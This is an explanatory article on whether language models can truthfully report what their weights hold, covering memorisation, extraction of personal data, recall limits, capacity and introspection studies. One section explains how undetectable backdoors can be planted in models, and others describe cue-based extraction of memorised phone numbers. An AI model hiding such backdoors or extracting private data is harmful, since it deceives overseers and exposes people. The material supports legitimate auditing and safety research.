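# Can a language model truthfully answer questions about what its weights contain?

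## What is being asked, and what it means for weights to contain something

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using the probabilities it computes for what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which can include people's contact details, whole copyrighted novels and instructions that would help someone do harm. A private person, a publisher or a regulator may want to know whether a particular model holds a particular item, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the chatbot. How reliable the reply is depends on what "holds" means and on where the reply comes from.

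### Weights, tokens and the forward pass

A model's weights, also called parameters, hold whatever it retains from training. They are numbers, and one of the models discussed below has about 70 billion of them. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs stretches of this text through the model and, after each stretch, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model further.

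Using the model means running forward passes. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay for lawyers, describes the steps. A program turns the user's prompt into tokens and feeds them into the first layer of a network. It uses the weights leading out of that layer to compute the values in the second, and repeats this for each layer until the last. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. A separate rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the prompt, and the next forward pass begins. If the rule always picks the most likely token, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Most products pick tokens partly at random, so their answers vary even when the weights stay the same.

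The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in view:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

The probability a model gives a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, while ten at 0.5 each give about one in a thousand. Memorisation, the storage of specific training text in a form that lets the model reproduce it, shows up as a high probability for that text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare it to a loaded die, because the model still assigns some probability to many continuations but one is much more likely than the rest.

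Every training text adjusts the same set of weights, so the trace of a text is spread over many weights and each weight carries traces of many texts. Nobody can therefore open the weights and find the row for one person or the file for one book. One can identify the particular 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary file on a disk, as Lemley and Cooper point out, but generally not those that make up a text in a model. Even the people who build models typically do not know exactly what the weights retain, or where. So a model has no index of its contents to use when a user asks about them, and it answers as it would any other question, with more forward passes through the same weights.

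### Three meanings of "contain"

Someone who asks whether a model contains a novel may be asking whether the novel was in the training data (membership), whether the model has memorised the novel and can reproduce it, or whether the model can use what it learned from the novel, for instance to answer a question about the plot. A model cannot memorise a novel, or learn from it directly, unless the novel or a near-copy was in the training data. But training on a novel does not guarantee that a model can recite it or use what it says, and a model can do one without the other.

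Lemley and Cooper report two results that show the difference between a book being in the training data and a model memorising it. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the reference text. (Whether that makes the weights a copy in law is a separate dispute.) The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. With prompts of various lengths, the model wrote plausible prose that was not Kadrey's, but it included the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which the prompt had not supplied. So the model could use some information about the novel without being able to recite it. That information need not have come from the novel, since a model trained only on reviews of it could have picked up the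 same names.

A model can also output text that it never trained on and so cannot have memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to repeat passages, and it repeated training passages and unseen passages at equal rates. The chatbot was only copying from the prompt, but models also output unseen text in more serious tests. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages from outside it, because a model can sometimes predict ten tokens without having memorised them. Extraction, which means getting a model to output memorised material, is therefore evidence of memorisation only when the model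 assigns the text a higher probability than it assigns to similar text it cannot have seen.

By the same comparison, some 50-token passages from books counted as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even though the model gave them probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷. The weights can thus hold a measurable trace of a passage that nobody would ever see in the model's output. A failed extraction does not show that a text was missing from the training data or that the weights hold nothing of it.

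Models can often reproduce a fact that they cannot use, which is the least intuitive combination. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. One of the facts is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. With such steps, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded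 but could not recall directly. Wikipedia is close to a best case, because developers favour it as training data and other sites repeat its contents. A detail that appeared once on an obscure page is much less likely to be encoded.

### Three kinds of question

The wording of a question matters for the same reason. A cued question names the item, as in "Do you know the first line of *Sandman Slim*?" The prompt then includes the name, so every forward pass has access to tokens that may have appeared near the item in training. How much this helps depends on the cue. Calderon and colleagues supplied the whole preceding passage, about a hundred words, but a person asking about themselves usually supplies only a name.

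An inventory question, such as "Which private phone numbers do you have?", asks the model to list what its weights contain but names no specific item. Nothing in the prompt cues one number rather than another, and the model has no index to search. It will most likely answer with a general statement about language models, or with a few items that happen to be easy to produce.

"Confirm that you hold nothing about me" is an absence question, the most demanding kind. The reply "I hold nothing about you" is true only if no prompt would bring such material out. A user can check a "yes" to a cued question by asking for the item and comparing it with the original, but has no comparably easy way to check a claim that something is missing.

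### Accuracy, honesty and guessing

A model can give a false answer without lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure inaccuracy and lying separately. A model is inaccurate when its belief does not match the facts. It lies when it says something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept the statement. To establish a belief, they ask the model the same question three times in neutral terms, and they record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent.

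This method works reasonably well for the US poverty rate, but less well when the subject is the model's own weights. Suppose a chatbot has learned to say that it stores no personal data. It will say so both under pressure and in neutral conversation, so by this method it counts as honestly stating a belief, even if the belief is wrong. The consistency might only reflect a well-learned sentence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for such cases by calling honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Accuracy is easier to handle, since in principle one can compare the answer with the training data or with what the model can be made to produce.

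Even an accurate self-report, meaning a true statement by a model about itself, may carry no information about that model. Asked whether it trained on Wikipedia, a chatbot will probably say yes and be right. So would anyone who had read a few articles about AI, and models train on a great many such articles. Developers also train chatbots in how to describe themselves. All of a model's answers depend on its weights in the trivial sense that the weights compute them. What matters is whether the answer would have been different if this particular item had never been in the training data. If it would have been the same either way, the answer is a guess about language models in general. (Whether a model has privileged access, information about itself that an outsider with the same records lacks, is a further question.)

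### The model and the product around it

Most people use a language model as one component of a product, and the other components can add or remove information. A web search tool fetches pages and puts their text into the prompt. *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how ChatGPT can also keep information from past chats and use it to personalise later answers. A phone number that a user mentioned last month may therefore come back today from stored user memory, even if the weights don't contain it. An output filter is separate software that checks what the model has generated and blocks some of it, without changing the weights.

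Several of these components were involved when the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his phone number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT produced a real number that had been his until a few years earlier. The number seemed to come from a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, and Novak describes the chatbot as searching for the answer. If so, the number came from the web, and the episode is no evidence about the weights. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused, which is no evidence about the weights either. Gemini did name Novak when he entered a number that he gives out publicly and asked whose it was. So the direction of the question mattered here too, although a search could also explain that answer.

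### One question, four explanations

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether it knows her phone number. She gives her full name and town, and has switched off web search and memory. The chatbot replies, "No, I don't have that information."

The number may be absent from the weights, either because it was never in the training data or because it was there once and left no trace. In that case the reply is accurate, though the chatbot might well have given it without any evidence of whether the weights contained the number.

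The weights may instead store the number in a way that this wording doesn't trigger. Perhaps it appeared on a tennis club's old web page after the words "to book a court, call", with Ana's name nowhere near it. Something similar may have happened to Fernando, a Spanish engineer. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that he received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from strangers looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where he could trace the error, Gemini had given out his number in most cases and ChatGPT in one. We can't tell from the calls whether the digits came from the weights, a web page or chance. But a chatbot can give out a person's number without connecting it to that person, so the same product can produce both "I don't know Fernando's number" and the number itself.

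Weights can also store information too weakly for a user to notice. Suppose seven digits of Ana's number are unpredictable, so a blind guess is right once in ten million tries. If the model produced the right digits once in a hundred thousand tries, it would be doing a hundred times better than chance. This would be good evidence that the weights contain the number, provided the model didn't do the same for similar numbers from outside its training data. But Ana would still have to ask roughly a hundred thousand times to see her number once.

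A third explanation is refusal. Developers train chatbots to withhold private contact details, and Claude told Novak that sharing them "raises serious privacy concerns". Unlike that reply, "I don't have that information" is a claim about what the model contains, but training that rewards a model for not giving out numbers may reinforce either reply. The model can also learn to refuse when asked about people whose numbers it doesn't contain, so even an open refusal does not show that it contains the number.

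Finally, the model may have generated the correct digits before an output filter detected a phone number and replaced it with a stock sentence. In that case, Ana isn't reading the model's answer.

Ana sees the same sentence in all four cases. Running the weights without the surrounding product would bypass the filter. Other wordings, or a version of the model from before its refusal training, might get past the refusal. Prompting the model with the line from the tennis club's page might produce the stored number. If none of these methods produces the number, it may be absent, or it may be stored but produced only by a prompt that nobody has tried.

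## Theory: what a model could report about its own weights

Prompting a model with the line from the tennis club's web page might produce Ana's number when a direct question fails, because a forward pass works only on the text it is given. This limits what any model can report about its weights, though less strictly than researchers concluded in 2023.

### Using weights without reading them

Activations are the values a forward pass computes at each layer. The first ones come from the prompt, so all the later ones depend on it too.

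A layer with only two weights shows what this means for stored content. Suppose the weights hold two phone extensions, 41 for Ana and 73 for Ben, and the layer computes

output = 41 × (first input) + 73 × (second input)

If the inputs (1, 0) stand for "Ana" and (0, 1) for "Ben", the layer gives the right extension for each name. A vaguer prompt such as "someone at the club" might become (0.5, 0.5), and the output would then be 57, which is nobody's extension. No input makes the layer output a list of its weights, or even how many there are. A user could get both extensions by trying both names, but someone who had never heard of Ben would have no reason to try his.

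Real models have many layers, thousands of inputs to each layer, and weights that each help store many facts. In these models too, the weights act on activations, and no layer takes the weights as input. An AI agent with access to its own weight file could open it as data, but it would see billions of unlabelled numbers, just as an outside analyst would.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how language models recite memorised text. They trained two copies of an open model from the same starting point and added extra passages to the training text of one. When this copy recited an extra passage, they replaced the activations at one token of the prompt with activations from unrelated text and checked whether the next token changed. Only some of the recited tokens depended on the prompt in this way. The model produced the rest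 as it would any likely continuation. So the model partly rebuilds a memorised passage while reciting it, and may have no complete record to consult before it starts.

### What each kind of question supplies

In a cued question, Ana's name can raise the probability of the right digits. But the answer to "Do you know Ana's number?" is yes or no, and the model doesn't have to retrieve the digits to produce either word.

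In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues tested cued prompts on multilingual models with public training data and up to 13 billion parameters. Given the 100 tokens that came before an email address in its training data, the largest model completed the address in 1.08% of cases. The figure for phone numbers was 0.23%, and many of the correct completions came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for instance in a nearly identical fax number. Prompts built only from a person's details produced a handful of correct phone numbers, all of which also appeared in the person's email address. These prompts produced more correct email addresses, but about 80% of those were at public domains such as Gmail and could mostly be guessed from the person's name. A model can therefore answer a cued question correctly by guessing from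 the cue.

An inventory question, such as "Please list some personal email addresses," gives the model no cue. Luo and colleagues sampled 20,000 replies per language to requests like this. Under 1% of the addresses and numbers in the replies were real, and cued prompts had produced none of those real ones. So a model's list is a poor sample of what its weights hold. The models tested are small by current standards, and larger ones memorise more, so the percentages will not carry over. But larger models' lists will probably still differ from what cued prompts produce, because a generic request favours whatever is easy to produce without a cue.

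Absence questions are harder because a denial is true only if no prompt would bring the item out, and each attempt tests only one prompt. A failed attempt is still evidence, and its strength depends on r, the chance that this prompt would have brought the item out if the weights contained it. Ignoring lucky guesses,

odds that the item is stored, after a failure = odds before × (1 − r)

For well-known facts, r can be high. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 74% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded when the question reversed the order of the original text. At that rate, one failure would lower the probability that the model had encoded the fact from 50% to about 21%. The rate is lower for obscure facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the facts it had encoded from popular pages but 63% of those from rarely visited ones. Nobody knows r for a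 private phone number cued by a name. If it were 1%, a failure would lower the probability that the number was encoded from 50% to 49.7%, and Ana would learn almost nothing from the reply.

Asking a model the same question a hundred times provides less evidence than a hundred independent attempts would, because attempts that all lack the same cue tend to fail together. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of recalling a fact that the weights contain, a hundred failures would multiply the odds that the fact is there by 0.37.

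### The early experiments

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested this picture on models that are now old. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, to memorise passages under a title or a number. Given the title or number, the model recited the whole passage exactly in 85% to 95% of cases. When asked for one particular sentence, it succeeded 34.5% of the time, mostly with opening sentences. It scored 97.0% when the prompt contained the passage, and 98.5% when it first recited the passage from memory and then picked out the sentence. So the weights did contain the missing sentences, but the model usually had to recite the passage from the beginning to reach them.

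The direction in which training text stated a fact mattered even more than position. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, each in thirty wordings. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. GPT-4 showed a milder version with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Models reversed a fact easily when the prompt contained it.

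Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same limit with much more training data. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained models that could answer almost any question about a named person. They then tested inverse search, giving the details and asking for the person. The models scored close to zero, even when the question listed every detail in the biography and asked only for a first name. Accuracy rose only if the training text had put some of the details before the name. Order also mattered within a single fact. A model could state someone's full date of birth but fail to give the year alone, because the year had always followed the month and day. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models cannot serve as databases.

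Both results apply to ordinary requests, such as entering a phone number and asking whose it is, as Novak did with Gemini. That request is an inverse search. According to the 2023 results, a model that had only seen the name before the number should fail at it, even if it could give the number when given the name.

### What later work changed

Much of the reversal curse depends on the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy in both directions after training on both orders. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised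 a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing the training data.

These remedies do not give a model a general way to look up facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models trained to answer in both directions still represented a fact and its reverse very differently. They seem to store the two separately, each with its own cue.

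Prompting can also help, without any new training. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the line before a given line in 50 famous texts, mostly nursery rhymes, poems and speeches. Models often failed when asked directly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on all 50 texts when prompted to write out everything around the line first and then pick the answer from what they had written. This is the recitation trick from GPT-2, and it works because the model's output becomes part of the input to its next forward pass.

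Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do something similar unprompted. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It also reduced the share of facts that the strongest models could not recall to 11–12%. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, which served as cues. When they gave the model a short list of these facts and switched reasoning off, it kept most of the benefit. Invented facts also served as cues, but they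 made a wrong final answer more likely.

Reasoning at length clearly helps with public facts, but the 2023 results may still be the better guide for a detail that appeared once, in one order. Calderon and colleagues argue that failures on reversed questions are failures of recall, since models recognised the right answer in multiple-choice tests as often for reversed questions as for direct ones. But a multiple-choice question supplies the name, so the model may be using the forward association to check each option. Wikipedia facts also appear all over the web, often in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order and found no reverse link. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning does not by itself guarantee that a model can retrieve in reverse a fact it learned forwards.

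### How much fits in an answer

Even with perfect recall, a model could not fit everything it stores into an answer of ordinary length. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure and an earlier estimate of 2 bits, and gives a range of 2 to 4.

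For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation is

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes

A 1,000-word answer has roughly 1,300 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so the answer can carry at most about 22,000 bits. Reporting as much information as the weights can hold would take more than 11 million such answers, and a single answer of a million tokens would cover less than 0.01% of the capacity. If the capacity were only 2 bits per parameter, it would still take more than 6 million 1,000-word answers, and the million-token answer would cover about 0.012%. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their estimate to a model with 70 billion parameters is an extrapolation, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

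By the same estimate, a model can keep very little of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. The model can memorise some texts in full only by keeping almost nothing specific about most of the others, so a developer's list of training data is a poor guide to what the weights contain.

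Capacity rules out a full printout of what the weights contain, but it still allows some inventories, because a few words can name a whole novel. Capacity also doesn't prevent a model from answering cued and absence questions, since a yes or no takes one bit and seven unpredictable digits take about 23. For these questions, the obstacle is finding the right cue.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient inspection finds

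The obstacles so far have been accidental, but a developer who wanted to hide something could create much greater ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their setting, a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret key can set off. For example, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the seller can tell any applicant how to change a few digits on the form so that the model approves the loan.

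One way to plant a backdoor in any model uses digital signatures, which are normally used to verify who sent a message. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature. If it is, the component overrides the output. Otherwise, the original model answers as before. Forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation, so a tester who can only submit inputs has no realistic chance of finding even one on which the altered model differs from the original.

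Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the added component, so the researchers also described a backdoor that stays hidden even under full inspection. The trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method requires. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems of the kind that underlie newer encryption standards. It also covers only two simple kinds of network, neither of which is a language model.

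Later work has both limited and extended these results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, unlike those of a pre-trained model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended full-inspection results to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. They also note that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key could manipulate the model at least as effectively as someone with it. Other researchers have a version for language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use.

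Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proved that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind the trigger, essentially by repeating the attacker's training. This helps after an incident has exposed some triggers, but an inspector who has no examples cannot use it to determine whether a backdoor exists.

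If a backdoored model reported a planted behaviour when asked and the clean version did not, asking would be an efficient test for telling them apart. Where the proofs rule out such a test, both models must give the same answer. For example, suppose someone wrapped a chatbot in the signature-checking component and had it release a stored document when the signature was valid. It would answer "Do you contain anything hidden?" exactly as it did before.

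These results concern deliberate hiding, and are no evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor or that ordinary memorised text is this hard to find. But they do mean that no general inspection can certify the absence of planted content in every model from an untrusted developer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself, including its random numbers, which would require the developer's cooperation. (Theorems on proving deletion raise related problems, which come up with audits of unlearning.)

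### How a model could do better

Self-report can still be useful for cued questions, because a model can attempt the recall before it answers. For example, if a user asks whether it can recite the opening of a novel, the model can write what it recalls, and the user can check that text against the book instead of relying on a bare "yes". A failed recitation doesn't establish whether the text is absent from the weights.

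A model can also write its own cues. For example, a reasoning model asked for private phone numbers could list towns, then clubs in each town, then the kind of sentence in which a club prints its number. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, at least for public facts. The search would produce a partial inventory. Each confirmed item would add to the minimum that the weights must hold, but the list would omit anything for which the model never writes a cue. A long search that finds nothing is also stronger evidence of absence than a bare "no", because searching raises r. Measuring how much stronger would require running the same search for similar items already known to be in the weights.

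Training might improve on both methods. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, by default, do not use reasoning to recall stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve this. That should help most with cued questions. A developer could also train a model on a catalogue of its training data, so that it could answer inventory questions about membership by ordinary recall. But the catalogue would list what the model was trained on, which is far more than its weights retain, and anyone who has the catalogue could read it directly.

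A more ambitious plan is to teach the general skill of reporting what weights contain, using many models whose contents the experimenters already know. Researchers have begun to train adapters, small sets of added weights, to describe what further training changed in a model. If the skill carries over to new content, it could help with all three kinds of question. The answer to an absence question would still be only a probability, and it would be trustworthy only for items similar to those used to test the skill.

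## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model trained to report on its own weights would be worth asking only if its answers drew on information that outsiders lack. Many true self-reports, such as a chatbot's statement that it trained on Wikipedia, don't meet this condition. Since 2024, researchers have studied whether models can give self-reports that do.

### Two conditions

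*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that a model introspects, meaning that it examines its own internal states. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent its own processing, such as "I produced that answer by guessing", and base its report on that representation. Singh and colleagues point out that a model also uses its activations to judge that a film review is hostile, but nobody calls this introspection because it is first-order computation, which is about the text.

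The statement about Wikipedia is correct but meets neither condition. It requires no access to the model's internal states, and the model may retrieve it just as it retrieves the capital of France.

A report can also have privileged access without second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, yet it would involve no representation of the activations as the model's own. It would still be useful to someone worried about tampering, though it would give a false alarm if something harmless made the activations large. Privileged access therefore matters more to a person asking about stored data. Second-order computation matters mainly because a report based on a crude cue may be wrong in untested situations.

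The answer also depends on what the outsider can do. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker standard to crediting a patient with introspection for correctly reading a thermometer.

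Their own experiment was about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentences, and no better than chance.

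### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provided the first substantial evidence for privileged access. It asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the response it would give if told to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u", and it had to do so without writing out any reasoning first.

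Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained them further (fine-tuning) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on datasets not used in that training. To check whether the examples alone explained the improvement, they trained a second model on the same examples about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

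In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%. If GPT-4o had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

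Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which a model works out the answer it would give and extracts the requested property from it, all in one forward pass. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, since an outsider who sees only the prompt can't tell that this model would write "Fuji". But they argue that it needs no second-order computation, because the model is only extracting a letter from an ordinary answer.

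Self-simulation would give models a real but narrow advantage over outsiders. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response, probably because one forward pass cannot simulate a long text. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. Even where self-prediction works, anyone who can use the model can get the answer more reliably by giving it the original prompt.

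### The near-twin test

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are so different. A fairer test would use an outsider almost identical to Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

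In one experiment, they gave each model the beginning of a text and two possible next words. They calculated its preference directly from its probabilities:

direct preference = log P(word 1 | text so far) − log P(word 2 | text so far)

If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers in words should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. In one experiment, researchers measured how much more probability a model gave to word 1 than to word 2 as the continuation of a text. They then asked the model which continuation was better, and measured how strongly it favoured the answer "1" over "2". Another experiment did the same with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not.

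They did not. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model paired with itself did no better than its similarity to itself would predict. The match was also weak. In the grammar experiment the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

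Of all the studies of introspection discussed here, this one comes closest to asking about stored text, because memorisation shows up as a high probability for a particular text. The results give no reason to expect a model that assigns a very high probability to the next line of a novel to report this better than a similar model could. However, these are null results from open models without special training, and Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage only after training. Perhaps models can learn to use information about their own outputs but seldom learn it by default. Part of the advantage may also reflect the difference between the models, since nobody knows how well a near-twin of Llama would have done in that test.

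### Concepts injected into activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's activations without changing its text input, and asked the model whether it noticed. Lindsey did this work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

To represent a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, called a concept vector, that can be added to the activations at a chosen layer during another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

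At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its output, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The design guarantees privileged access in the successful trials, because the text was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected anything.

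Failures were much more common. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, but the concept still affected its output, which continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model lose track of the question or produce garbled text. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and offers only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state before reporting it. Representing a state before reporting it is roughly what Singh and colleagues mean by second-order computation.

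### What the models detect

In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is happening" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing and the prompt alone made the model's state unusual. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

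Singh and colleagues had to use open models, because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama scored near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularities could explain the original successes, but not that models are incapable of introspection.

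In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept, and the most common was "apple". In Lindsey's experiments, "apple" was also among the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. On this account, a model names the right concept because the injection makes it talk about that concept, which it would do even if it hadn't detected the injection.

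Other results are more favourable to the models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports no false alarms across varied prompts and shows that a simple bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain the detections. Removing the activation patterns that drive refusals improved detection by 53%, so models trained to refuse may report less about themselves than they could. The same might be true of a chatbot that denies storing personal data, although the experiment did not test this.

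Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that a model that detects an anomaly in its internal state is also introspecting if its report depends on that anomaly and does more than put it directly into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A vague sense that something is wrong would not reveal the position. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. The researchers also found a few components in each model that help select the position, and redirecting these components to a different position often changed the answer to that position. But they had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and the Llama model wrongly named a position in more than a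 third of the trials without an injection.

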